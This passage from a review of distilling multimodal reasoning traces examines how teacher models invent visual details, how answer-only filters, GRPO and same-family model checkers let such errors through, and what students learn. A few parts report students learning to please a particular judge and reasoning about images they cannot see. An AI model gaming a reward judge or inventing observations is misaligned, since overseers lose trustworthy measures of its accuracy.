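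VLAA-Thinking's retention rates have the same limitation. Its processing kept 94% of the examples from ArxivQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about scientific figures, but only 32% of those from VizWiz, the photographs taken by blind people. The difference suggests that R1 often lacked what it needed to answer questions about the photographs. ArxivQA's high rate doesn't show that its traces are accurate, since choosing among a few options is easier than producing an answer.

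Selecting hard questions can increase the share of false observations. Lin and colleagues also released a subset of 123,000 examples, keeping only questions that a smaller model got wrong in all four attempts. This makes training more efficient, but some questions are hard because the image is hard to read, and the teacher probably misreads those images more often too. If it misread 40% of images instead of 20%, the share of false observations among the kept traces in the first example would rise from 10% to 23%.

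*DRT* (2026) argues that a correct final answer is not enough to validate a trace, because the trace may treat an unverified estimate from the image as a premise. In a geometry problem, for instance, a teacher might judge by eye that two lines are equal and then use this as if the problem had stated it. *DRT* therefore also has a model verify the steps. By contrast, the verification prompt of *MMVistaReason* (2026) makes a correct final answer "the primary criterion" and the reasoning only a secondary check. The grader's task description mentions the question, the reference answer and the response, but not the image.

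### How often do right answers rest on false observations?

The most direct measurement comes from Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*. They tested several models on 150 IQ-test-style puzzles and manually checked the responses of the best one, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which solved 41% of them. Of its correct responses, 29.0% contained an error in perceiving the image, and only 54.8% had no errors of any kind.

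Checking the steps of the correct responses is how one would test an answer-only filter. But only about 62 of the 150 responses (41%) were correct, and 18 of those had perception errors, so the true rate of perception errors among correct responses could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 41%. The responses were also not training data, and the puzzles use abstract shapes and patterns, which are difficult for these models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a 2024 model, and newer teachers probably misread fewer such puzzles.

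Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MM-CoT*, have a much larger sample but a less specific measure. GPT-4o wrote short chains of three events about photographs and videos, such as a cause, something visible that follows from it, and an outcome. Fifteen paid annotators then checked more than 10,000 of these chains before they went into a benchmark. The share of faulty chains depended on the subject:

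| What the chain describes | Faulty before human checking | Faulty after |
|---|---|---|
| Poses and attributes | 4.8% | 0.4% |
| Motion and actions | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| Behaviour and motives | 14.2% | 1.3% |

Chains that depended more on interpretation were wrong more often. These figures include faulty logic as well as false observations, so the rate for observations alone must be lower. But a trace of several hundred words contains far more claims than a chain of three events, so it has more chances to go wrong. The prompt also lists a caption and a description of the visual content as GPT-4o's input, so some errors may have come from that text.

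More recent models still give right answers with doubtful reasoning. Sousa and colleagues tested nine, including two they had fine-tuned themselves. Four of the nine answered at least 79% of the spatial questions correctly, but more than 39% of those correct answers came with reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, marked as unfaithful to the scene graph. On 198 examples, the judge agreed with human annotators as well as they agreed with each other. But the judge was given the graph and not the image, so it may penalize a true observation that the graph leaves out, which makes the 39% an imperfect measure of invented observations.

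*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a model's performance on medical questions before and after distillation. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, 22.1% of the original model's steps were wrong, excluding steps the audit could not settle. On the 207 questions that both got wrong, the figure was 49.4%. Keeping only traces with correct answers would therefore have removed many bad steps, but more than one in five of the remaining steps would still have been wrong. These figures count errors of every kind, so they can't be compared directly with the 29.0% for perception errors.

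None of these measurements covers a released set of training traces. A search found no published audit in which people compared the observations in such a dataset with the images. The closest is the developers' own evaluation of *MMAT-1M*, in which another model, Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, scored every example and rated more than 89% as high-quality reasoning. But the scoring instructions define accuracy as reaching the correct final answer, which GPT-4o already had when it wrote the traces, so a high score was to be expected. None of the five criteria requires checking whether each observation is true.

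A small audit would be useful. Uppaal and colleagues had two people annotate 300 model responses to test their method. If people checked 400 randomly chosen traces from one of these datasets and found a false observation in 40, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%.

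## What do students learn from reasoning traces with invented observations?

Fine-tuning on distilled reasoning traces cut Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score by more than half in one study and raised it by about a fifth in another. The studies used different teachers, questions and tests, so invented observations are only one possible cause of the difference. A few later studies come closer to isolating the effect of invented observations.

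### The VLAA-Thinking students

Chen, Tu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on VLAA-Thinking, the dataset in which DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from captions. The models were Qwen2-VL with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion, all of which could already follow instructions. The vision encoders stayed frozen. The students then took six benchmarks of mathematical and logical questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average scores were:

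| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 25,000 | 21.6 |
| 126,000 | 12.7 |
| 55,000, all with self-correcting phrases | 21.3 |

Across all four models, scores fell by an average of 32% after training on 25,000 traces and 47% after 126,000. The 7-billion-parameter models lost about as much as the smaller ones.

Chen and colleagues blame "pseudo reasoning paths", in which the student picks up the look of R1's reasoning without the ability behind it. The student's traces become long, hesitant and less informative, and they include wrong steps. They also contain phrases in which the student seems to reconsider but doesn't really do so. R1 could at least reread its caption, but nothing in the training makes the student look at the image again.

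However, the scores don't show that these self-correcting phrases caused the damage. The set of 126,000 traces did the most damage, even though Chen and colleagues had removed traces with such phrases from it. The 55,000 traces that all contained such phrases did about as much damage as 25,000 traces without them.

The scores also can't show how much harm the invented observations did. R1's traces differ from Qwen's usual answers in length, tone and format as well as in accuracy, and further training of any kind can damage a model that is already well tuned. The smaller set contains the traces with the highest perplexity, those that two Qwen models predicted least well, so it isn't a random sample of the larger one. Separating these causes would require a second set of traces with the same length and style but only true observations.

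Some of the drop may have little to do with vision. On the WeMath and DynaMath benchmarks, the Qwen2.5-VL models' scores fell by as much as 98%. A student that misread more images would usually still get some questions right, so a near-total loss may mean that the students didn't finish their answers or gave them in a form that the scoring program didn't accept.

### Studies in which traces helped

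Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained the same four models on about 50,000 traces and got the opposite result. The teachers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, could see the images. The traces came from rejection sampling, which normally means generating several answers to a question and keeping the correct ones.

The table gives average scores on four mathematical benchmarks. It also includes results for reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

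| Student | Before training | Traces only | Reinforcement learning only | Traces, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

Every student improved after training on traces alone. Training on 2,000 traces worked about as well as reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples.

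Bansal, Sachan and colleagues worked on a much larger scale in *HONEYBEE*. Llama 4 Scout wrote 2.5 million traces for 350,000 image-question pairs, and the students were Perception Language Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. These students had a lot to gain, because their earlier training data had included too little written reasoning about images for them to produce it. After training, the 3-billion-parameter student beat its original version by 24.8% on MathVerse, a benchmark of mathematical diagrams.

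Such gains are weak evidence of what invented observations do to a student, as another HoneyBee result shows. When Bansal and colleagues added text-only problems and solutions to the training data, the average score on visual benchmarks rose by 7.5%. Their best attempt to improve perception, which put a caption of the image at the start of each trace, raised it by only 3.3%. Text-only problems can't have taught the students to see better, so a student can do better on these benchmarks by improving at mathematics, even if it also learns to invent details.

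Lin and colleagues also report strong results for their students. They fine-tuned instruction-following versions of Qwen3-VL on MMFineReason, whose traces came from a much larger model in the same family. Their 4-billion-parameter student outscored Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model twice its size, and their 8-billion-parameter student outscored a 30-billion-parameter model. The training plan included reinforcement learning on another 40,000 examples, which may explain some of these results.

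Training on only the hard questions, which made up 7% of the traces, produced scores nearly as high as training on the full set. If the teacher misread images more often on those questions, the extra false observations had little visible effect on the scores.

### Why the studies disagree

Chen and Yu got opposite results with the same four base models, so the choice of base model can't explain the difference. Filtering probably can't either, since both groups selected traces mainly by their final answers.

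The difference between the teachers is a more likely explanation. R1 had only captions, while Yu's teachers saw the images and had less to guess. This fits the view that invented observations harmed the students. But Yu's teachers also belonged to the same model family as the students, so their traces were closer to what the students would have written. Yu and colleagues warn that traces very unlike a model's own text can severely damage its ability to generalize.

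The subject matter differed too. About 30% of VLAA-Thinking's fine-tuning traces are about images from Visual Genome, a general photo collection, and another 27% are about figures from scientific papers. Only a fifth come from its two mathematics datasets, although the benchmarks test mathematics and logic. Yu and colleagues used datasets of geometry problems, charts, tables and school science, which are closer to what their benchmarks test.

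Finally, the two groups scored answers differently. Yu and colleagues used their own scripts and took the trained students' answers from a marked section at the end of each response. They also used four benchmarks, while Chen used six, so the same untrained model's scores of 41.5 in one study and 31.8 in the other don't contradict each other.

Unlike all of these, HoneyBee's students had no established way of reasoning about images that the traces could damage. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Yu's and Lin's students could already follow instructions and still improved.

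### Better traces from the same teachers

Comparisons between studies always change several things at once. Two studies instead kept the teacher the same and changed the quality of its text.

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ProSR*, trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to answer questions about spatial relations, such as where an object would be from another viewpoint. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the traces while looking at the images, with instructions to use three to six short steps and not to invent objects or layouts. Li and colleagues compared a filtered set with an unfiltered set of the same size:

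| Benchmark | Before training | Unfiltered traces | Filtered traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindCube | 40.6 | 64.9 | 68.4 |
| ViewSpatial | 43.9 | 43.8 | 45.6 |
| EmbSpatial | 78.9 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| SPAR-Bench | 33.0 | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Average | 49.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Filtering improved all four scores, by 2.3 points on average. But the unfiltered traces had already raised the average by 10.3 points. That gain came entirely from MindCube and SPAR-Bench, and the training data included questions from the same two sources.

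The filter requires a trace to have a right answer and a length between 40 and 400, and at least 4% of its words must be spatial expressions, such as "left", "behind" or "clockwise". It also limits repeated sentences and phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". It doesn't check whether the trace describes the image correctly. "The cup is left of the lamp" has one spatial expression in seven words, or 14%, and gets the same score even if the cup is on the right. The improvement could therefore come from shorter, more relevant traces, whether or not the filter removed any false observations.

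In ProSR, Gemini's traces helped Qwen, so the teacher and student don't have to come from the same family. In the studies discussed so far, students improved when the teacher saw the images and got worse when it had only captions. But just one of these teachers had only captions, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) corrected the visual claims directly. Their student models judged whether a picture persuasively conveys a message, such as "Reduce caffeine intake". Four teacher models, each from the same family as its student, received the picture and the correct verdict and wrote a short explanation.

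AI judges flagged 22.6% of the explanations. GPT-5 then rated the flagged ones and made minimal revisions to those with low ratings, and people checked the results. Hallucinated visual details made up 21.9% of the errors in the Phi and Gemma explanations and 17.7% in the Qwen and LLaVA ones. Unsupported inferences and leaps of logic were roughly twice as common.

Lee and colleagues trained students on 1,520 original or corrected explanations at a time, in five different mixtures of explanation types. The table gives the accuracy of the students' verdicts, with equal weight for persuasive and unpersuasive pictures:

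| Student | Main mixture, original | Main mixture, corrected | Average of five mixtures, original | Average of five mixtures, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 75.4% | 74.1% | 73.6% | 72.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 70.9% | 71.7% | 66.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.6% | 73.1% | 71.0% | 70.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68.6% | 67.0% | 66.6% | 67.2% |

In the main mixture, correction helped Phi and Gemma slightly and hurt Qwen and LLaVA. Lee and colleagues suggest that Phi and Gemma gained because their teachers had hallucinated more. The averages over all five mixtures don't support this, because Gemma got slightly worse and LLaVA slightly better. Only Phi improved clearly, and its student also trained on about 12% more text in the corrected version.

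Correcting an explanation can also change which evidence it emphasizes. For the message "Clean your home's windows", one teacher explained that a picture was unpersuasive because it focused on a person in despair. The corrected version adds the filthy windows and the cleaning supplies. These details describe the picture more accurately, but they could also be reasons to call it persuasive. Lee and colleagues found that students trained on corrected explanations recognized fewer unpersuasive pictures, though they don't claim this kind of change was the cause.

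These accuracies cover only the verdicts, so Lee and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra judge whether the image supported the students' explanations. It accepted 61.5% on average before training and 79.3% after training on the teachers' original explanations. It accepted between 79.9% and 85.6% of those original explanations, depending on the teacher.

The students thus ended up making slightly more unsupported claims than their teachers but far fewer than they had made before training. Tencent's caption experiment showed a similar pattern, with students' error rates close to those in their training text. Flawed traces can therefore make a student more accurate if the student invented even more before training. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-6 Astra was stricter than the human annotators. In 79% of their disagreements, it rejected an explanation that most annotators accepted.

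### Do trained reasoners look less at the image as they write?

A student might also learn from long traces to rely on its own text instead of the image. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) looked for this in three models trained to reason, R1-OneVision, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, the last of which Chen and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. They interrupted the models at various points in their reasoning and had them answer immediately. Accuracy rose with the early steps, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2% below its peak.

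Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's wrong answers by cause. It attributed 55.2% to perception errors, such as misread charts and invented details, and 33.1% to faulty logic. Vision-R1 was trained on R1's traces and then with reinforcement learning, so some of these errors may have come from the teacher. The study can't show how many, because it didn't compare Vision-R1 with a version trained on more accurate traces.

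Some perception errors disappeared when the model answered early. The paper describes these cases as 32.35% of perception errors, but it also calls them a majority, which is true only if 32.35% is a share of all errors. Either way, the figure is generous, because the paper counts an error as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any earlier stopping point. A model that guessed independently among four options at five points would be right at least once 76% of the time.

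In an example from Vision-R1, the share of attention that went to the image fell almost to nothing as the trace grew. Attention measures how much the model draws on each part of its input when it generates the next token. Some of this fall is expected because a longer trace gives the model more text to divide its attention among. Inserting the image again at four points in the trace was a better test, and it raised accuracy by about 1.5% compared with ordinary reasoning. Low attention to the image therefore seems to cause some errors, but probably not most of them.

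### What later reinforcement learning repairs

Many developers fine-tune a student on traces and then use reinforcement learning to improve it further. Most of the studies here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The student writes several responses to the same question, and each gets a reward $R_i$, mainly for a correct final answer. GRPO then computes

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

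and makes the tokens of a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a student writes eight responses, and the three with the right answer each earn a reward of 1. Each of these three gets $A_i = 1.29$, and each of the other five gets $-0.77$. If one of the right answers follows from a misread image, training reinforces the misreading as strongly as the correct observations in the other two. A response that describes the image perfectly but gets the wrong answer because of an arithmetic mistake becomes less likely. Like an answer-only filter, GRPO therefore does little about misreadings that don't affect the answer.

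Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 2,100 geometry problems after replacing every image with either a blank one or a random one from the dataset. In both cases, the student got better at normal problems with the right images. Training on the correct images gave this model the best benchmark average, but in some other cases the corrupted images worked as well or better.

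The students may still have learned something useful. Zhang and colleagues point out that some of the rewarded responses contain sound reasoning from the text of the problem, which the student can apply elsewhere. But a rise in accuracy during reinforcement learning isn't evidence that the student perceives images more accurately.

Li and colleagues found signs that GRPO can make a student depend less on the image. On 480 questions with blank images, their student's accuracy rose from 36.9% after training on traces to 53.5% after GRPO. The share of questions it answered the same way with and without the image rose from 38.5% to 57.9%. Meanwhile, its average on five benchmarks with normal images rose from 60.8 to 64.0. The student had probably learned to predict likely answers from the questions alone, and it still wrote out reasoning about pictures it couldn't see.

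Chen and Yu also disagree about whether students should learn from traces before reinforcement learning. In Chen's experiments, training on traces first lowered the final results by an average of 12.7%, and a smaller set of traces had a similar effect. In Yu's, it raised them by 1.0 to 4.5 points with GRPO. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the effect ranged from a gain of 7.0 points for the weakest student to a loss of 0.1 for the strongest. Reinforcement learning can evidently build on some traces, but it doesn't reliably undo the damage from others.

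Both groups agree that reward is a poor guide to progress. In Chen's experiments, student models that had first trained on traces began reinforcement learning with higher rewards but ended with lower scores. Yu and colleagues saw rewards keep rising while accuracy on WeMath fell.

A reward that depends on the image can correct some of this. ProSR penalizes the student if, when a blank image replaces the real one, its answer stays the same and its uncertainty follows a similar course through the trace. It also penalizes traces in which uncertainty rises again near the end. With both penalties, the student's accuracy on blank images fell to 32.1%, and its benchmark average rose to 69.3.

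These penalties don't check what the student writes about the image. In one of the paper's examples, the trained student had to work out whether a bus stop was to the left or right of someone facing the same way as a minibus. It found both objects and rechecked the minibus's orientation, but still chose the wrong side.

Tian and colleagues came closer to rewarding true observations. At several points in a trace, their method asks the student whether claims about details in the image are true or false and rewards it for answering correctly. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored 2% to 4% higher on average than strong comparison models. The method works only if the claims are labeled correctly, because the student would be rewarded for accepting an invented detail if a false claim were labeled "true".

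## Can similar models catch the errors when they grade students or filter data?

People can't check millions of training examples by hand, so developers usually have a model do it. They also use models to grade the students. The checker or grader is often the teacher itself or a closely related model. Such a model can catch many errors, but it tends to miss errors it would make itself, and without the image it can't distinguish invented details from real ones.

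### GPT-4 as LLaVA's grader

Liu and colleagues graded LLaVA with text-only GPT-4, the same model that had written its training data. They used their data pipeline to write three questions about each of 30 COCO photographs. LLaVA answered each question from the photograph, and GPT-4 wrote a reference answer from the captions and bounding boxes. GPT-4 then received the question, the captions and boxes, and both answers, and scored each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail.

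The table gives LLaVA's score as a percentage of the reference's, for versions trained on different parts of the data:

| Instruction data | Conversation | Detailed description | Complex reasoning | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 83.1% | 75.3% | 96.5% | 85.1% |
| Conversations, 5% of the descriptions, 10% of the reasoning items | 81.0% | 68.4% | 91.5% | 80.5% |
| Conversations only | 76.5% | 59.8% | 84.9% | 73.8% |
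| None | 22.0% | 24.0% | 18.5% | 21.5% |

Adding about 1,150 descriptions (5% of the total) and a tenth of the reasoning items raised LLaVA's description score by 8.6 points. So few examples probably taught LLaVA little about recognizing objects. It more likely learned what kind of description is written by GPT-4, which also graded its answers.

GPT-4 can score a Plausible but invented detail above a true but unusual one, or above no detail at all. Suppose that one suitcase in the photograph of people loading an SUV is green. The boxes record a suitcase, but neither they nor the captions give its colour. If one student writes "a green suitcase" and another writes "a black suitcase", GPT-4 can't tell from its input which is true. It can only judge which sounds more plausible, and black suitcases are common. A third student that writes just "a suitcase" may lose marks for lack of detail.

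It can also mark a correct answer wrong. In that photograph, the boxes list four bags, probably because annotators labelled one twice. A student that correctly counted three would contradict both the boxes and a reference answer that repeated the mistake.

Shared style also makes the score harder to interpret. GPT-4 may have overrated LLaVA's answers because LLaVA had learned to write like it. But GPT-4 was comparing those answers with its own, and any preference for its own text would have lowered LLaVA's score. The 85.1% doesn't show how large either effect was.

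Liu and colleagues also built a harder test, on which LLaVA scored 67.3%. It has 60 questions about 24 varied images, which people described in great detail. Even these descriptions left gaps. LLaVA answered "yes" when asked whether an open fridge in one image contained strawberry-flavoured yogurt. The paper treats this as an error because the fridge contains only yogurt and strawberries. But the description lists the flavour of one small cup as unknown, so a grader that relied on it could not rule out strawberry.

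When GPT-4 graded one set of LLaVA's answers three times, the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The grades were consistent, but GPT-4 could have accepted the same invented details each time.

### GPT-5.1 checks its own traces

A grader's mistakes distort a score, whereas a filter's mistakes end up in the training data. *DRT* uses GPT-5.1 both to write reasoning traces and to filter them. GPT-5.1 writes several candidate traces for each question, with instructions to omit a detail that the image doesn't clearly support "instead of guessing". In a separate request, it gets a candidate trace and the correct answer, and decides whether three statements are true:

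- Visible evidence supports every claim about the image.
- Every deduction follows from the evidence, the question or established knowledge.
- The final answer is right.

The trace enters the data only if all three are true. This filter is stricter than one that checks only the answer, because a trace that reaches the right answer from a misread image should fail the first test. But the paper's description of the filter includes no pass rate or comparison with human judgements, so we don't know how many false observations it catches.

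It's also unclear whether GPT-5.1 received the image when it checked the traces. The prompt for writing traces refers to "the provided image(s)", but the prompt for checking them doesn't mention a provided image. The paper defines a question as including its image, so the developers probably attached it. Even then, a model that misread a length in a diagram as 8 when it wrote the trace may well make the same mistake when it checks it.

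For an earlier training stage, GPT-5.1 rewrote 200,000 traces from the Vision-R1 data in a shorter format with a separate section for visual evidence. It received only the question and the old trace, with instructions to extract the visual evidence mentioned in the trace. In that data, DeepSeek-R1 had reasoned from a text description of the image, so anything it invented about the image could now appear in the visual evidence section.

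GPT-5.1 also counted the hallucinated steps in the students' traces. One model therefore wrote the reference traces, approved them and measured the results.

### A filter that tests consistency

*RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to compare two generated images and explain which is better. Existing datasets record which image people preferred but not why, so a teacher model, Qwen3-VL-32B, supplied the reasons. It saw the images and the request they were generated from, was told which one people preferred, and wrote a comparison with scores for aspects such as visual quality.

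To filter the comparisons, Wang and colleagues gave each one back to the teacher without the hint and asked which image was preferred. They kept the comparisons from which the teacher correctly identified the image that people had preferred, about 72% of the total. Some of the rejected comparisons described things that weren't in the image, such as "a clear sunset in the background."

However, the printed prompt for this test contains only the request and the text of the comparison. The teacher can't check the images for the sunset, so it rejects the comparison only when the text favors the wrong image. If people preferred the image that supposedly had the sunset, the invented sunset would help the comparison pass. The text also includes a winner for each aspect, so the teacher may not need the descriptions.

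An invented detail in an accepted comparison can then spread. The teacher next rates each image separately, with that comparison as a hint and the instruction "Act as if you assess by your own judgement." The sunset may then appear in a second training text, presented as a fresh observation.

The human preferences added information that the teacher lacked. The 8-billion-parameter student agreed with people more often than its teacher did on all five tests, though on some only slightly. On one test with edited images, the student scored 80.1%, against 76.3% for the teacher and 62.8% for a student trained on the teacher's text without this method. But these tests measure only which image the model prefers, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the student inherits the teacher's systematic blind spots.

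### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose a teacher's text contains 100 false claims, and a checker misses 20% of them for reasons unrelated to why the teacher made them. Only 20 remain. Now suppose that the checker misreads the image in the same way as the teacher in half of the cases. It accepts those 50 claims and misses 20% of the other 50, so 60 remain. In general, if the checker shares a fraction $s$ of the teacher's errors and misses a fraction $r$ of the rest, the fraction that remains is

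$$s + (1-s)\,r.$$

One could also use three checkers and delete a claim if any of them objects. The table shows how many of the 100 false claims remain if $r$ is 20%, all three checkers share the same misreadings, and their other misses are independent:

| Errors shared with the teacher | Remaining after one checker | Remaining after three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 40 | 25.6 |
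| 50% | 60 | 50.4 |
| 75% | 80 | 75.2 |

Adding more checkers nearly eliminates independent errors but doesn't reduce the errors the checkers share. HalluciDoctor's three-model check may have had this problem, since two of its models belonged to the BLIP family.

Filtering also changes the mix of errors in the student's training data. Suppose that of 100 traces, 60 are correct, 30 contain an error that the checker can detect, and 10 contain a misreading that the checker also makes. If it catches 24 of the 30 and passes everything else, 76 traces remain. The share with an error falls from 40% to 21%, but the share with a shared misreading rises from 10% to 13%, and these misreadings now make up most of the remaining errors. They are also likely to be systematic, which makes them easier for a student to learn than random errors.

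A developer could easily miss this problem by testing the checker on planted errors, such as a randomly changed colour. The checker might catch 80% of those and still miss most of the teacher's own mistakes. In a better test, people would mark false claims in the teacher's text, and the developer would count how many the checker accepts.

### Do models make the same mistakes?

A model often repeats its own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that models tended to invent the same objects in an image even when the prompt changed, so asking the same model again with a reworded prompt is a weak check.

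Different models' errors overlap less, at least among the student models of 2023. Hu and colleagues compared these and found that the false details they produced most often differed. But models can share a bias toward plausible claims, as Saito and colleagues found with Llama 4's preference for false sentences. A checker that can't make out a detail in an image may therefore accept a false claim about it for the same reason that the teacher wrote it. None of these studies measured how often one model accepts another's false claims, which developers need to know.

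*DRT* compares judges from three model families, but it can't settle whether similar models catch these errors. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B compared the student's traces with GPT-5.1's reference traces and set the rewards. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash later scored the same traces, 16 for each of 1,000 questions at three points in training. Their rewards correlated with Qwen's at about 0.94.

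The three judges agree closely, but they all had the same references, and the judging prompt contains only text. If GPT-5.1 had invented a length in a reference trace, all three could have given the student credit for repeating it. The reward also depends heavily on the final answer, which is easy for judges to agree on.

The average rewards show something else:

| Judge | Before reinforcement learning | After 200 steps | Gain |
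|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, used in training | 0.602 | 0.920 | 0.318 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.600 | 0.867 | 0.267 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.618 | 0.891 | 0.273 |

The student was also a Qwen model, but at the start the Qwen judge scored it no higher than the other judges did, so there is no sign here that the judge favoured its own family. By the end, the Qwen judge gave the highest scores, and about 15% of the gain in its scores did not appear in the other judges' scores. The student had apparently learned in part to give answers that this judge scored highly. The effect on its answers was probably small, because training with four different judges led to average accuracies between 66.7% and 67.5%.

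### Why checking can be easier than writing

There is a good case for using models as checkers even if they share some of the teacher's weaknesses. A model that describes a kitchen has to choose what to mention and how to word it, and continue until the description seems complete. A checker can answer one narrow question, such as whether there is a kettle on the stove. It doesn't need to add details to fill out a paragraph, and it can answer "no" or "unclear" without disrupting a description.

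Liu and colleagues report early support for this view on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. LLaVA answered 90.9% correctly and text-only GPT-4 answered 82.7%. When the two disagreed, GPT-4 received both answers and gave a final one, which raised accuracy to 92.5%. The weaker model could improve on the stronger because it made different mistakes. But GPT-4 helped mostly on questions that didn't require seeing an image. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on questions without any accompanying text or image and by only 1.0 point on questions with an image.

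Models don't always report problems they can detect. LLaVA-1.5 became much better at recognizing unanswerable questions about photographs once its prompt told it to reply "Unanswerable" to such questions, so asking a model directly to look for a problem can reveal errors that an ordinary request doesn't.

However, MiniGPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions rarely contradicted its captions, so questioning it would probably have exposed few of the details it made up. Some judgements are also harder than checking whether an image contains a kettle. Choosing the better of two images, for example, depends on taste as well as perception. On one test in *RationalRewards* with pairs of generated images, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human preference 74.4% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%.

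### Checkers with other inputs

A checker is less likely to repeat the teacher's errors if it has information the teacher lacked. For example, a sign that is too small to read in a reduced copy of the whole picture can be legible in a full-resolution crop. A detector or text-recognition program also works differently from a language model and is less likely to add details just because they sound plausible.

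In *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026) tested this approach with a model that acts as its own teacher. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote a caption, some reasoning and an answer for each multiple-choice question. FG-CLIP then scored how well the caption fitted the image, PaddleOCR read any text in the image, and a third program measured how closely the caption matched that text.

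The required scores depend on $t$, the share of the image that text covers:

$$\tau_{\text{text}} = t\,\tau_{\text{text}}^{\max}, \qquad \tau_{\text{image}} = (1-t)\,\tau_{\text{image}}^{\max}.$$

For a street photograph without writing, the text requirement is zero and only the caption's match to the image counts. If text covers 80% of a picture, the caption needs 20% of the maximum image score and 80% of the maximum text score.

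In the first stage, Sharma and colleagues trained the model on examples that had an acceptable caption and a right answer. In the second, they added questions on which the caption had passed but the answer was wrong. The model tried these again with its caption in the prompt, and they kept the new reasoning if it led to the right answer. The table gives accuracy on two subjects:

| Stages | Checks, besides a right answer | Language | Common sense |
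|---|---|---|---|
| First only | None | 49.8% | 62.4% |
| First only | Both tools | 60.7% | 69.5% |
| Both | Text recognition only | 61.1% | 60.4% |
| Both | Image match only | 56.9% | 69.9% |
| Both | Both tools | 64.9% | 72.7% |

Within the first stage, checking the captions raised accuracy by 10.9 points on language questions and 7.0 on common-sense questions. As expected, each tool helped most on the images suited to it. The language images contain a lot of text, while most of the common-sense images are everyday scenes, where text recognition helps little.

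The gains were smaller for a stronger model. With Qwen2-VL-7B, the full method beat the better of two answer-filtered alternatives by 1.9 points on language and 3.7 on common sense, compared with 14.7 and 7.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

These tests mainly measure whether answers are correct, so they don't show directly how many invented details the tools removed. Sharma and colleagues also used the part of HallusionBench that tests reading text in images. Their LLaVA student scored 60.1%, and the better answer-filtered student scored 55.2%. The percentages match a test of 143 questions, on which the gap would be only seven answers.

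The check is also coarse. FG-CLIP gives one score for a whole caption, so a caption with ten true details and an invented kettle could still pass. FG-CLIP is also related to CLIP, the encoder that LLaVA uses, so the two may miss some of the same things. A detector that searched for each object separately would come closer to checking individual claims. Wang and colleagues already use one, GroundingDINO, to mark the flaws that their finished model identifies in an image. They could also have used it to check the objects mentioned in the training text, including the sunset.

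## Which changes to the data reduce inherited errors, and what do they cost?

Checkers and filters work on text the teacher has already written. Developers can also restrict what the teacher writes about, add questions whose right answer is "no", or have people rather than the teacher describe the images. Most of these changes reduce hallucination on at least one test. Several also make the student's answers shorter, which lowers many error rates even if the student is no more accurate about each object it mentions.

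### Asking only what the captions can answer

A text-only teacher has to guess when a request goes beyond its captions. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) introduced CAP2QA, a method that rules out such requests. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes short questions and answers from human captions of COCO images. The prompt includes the rule "Any content should be included by the given context" and forbids questions that the caption can't answer. A program then removes pairs that mention the caption itself, such as those containing "according to the caption".

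The resulting dataset has about 874,000 questions on 123,000 images. Its answers average 5.4 words, compared with 60.7 for the LLaVA data.

The paper compares the two datasets by fine-tuning the same InstructBLIP model on each and asking both students "What objects are in the image?" The student trained on LLaVA data named an object that wasn't in the image in 76% of its answers, and the CAP2QA student did so in 9%. The CAP2QA student also found more of the real objects (32%, compared with 21%), so its lower error rate didn't come from naming fewer of them. But the paper doesn't match answer lengths, so the gap between 76% and 9% probably overstates the difference in accuracy.

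The CAP2QA student also answered questions more accurately, scoring 56.8% on VQAv2, a large set of everyday questions about images, compared with 49.6% for the other student. An answer gets credit if the right word appears anywhere in it, which should favour longer answers.

CAP2QA's data is less detailed as a result. It contains no long descriptions, and it covers colours, positions and background objects only if a caption mentions them. It also gives the student no practice with questions that can't be answered from the image. Human captions can also be wrong, and the prompt would allow a question about the "hotel for dogs" that one COCO annotator reported in the snow.

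### Rewriting captions around their keywords

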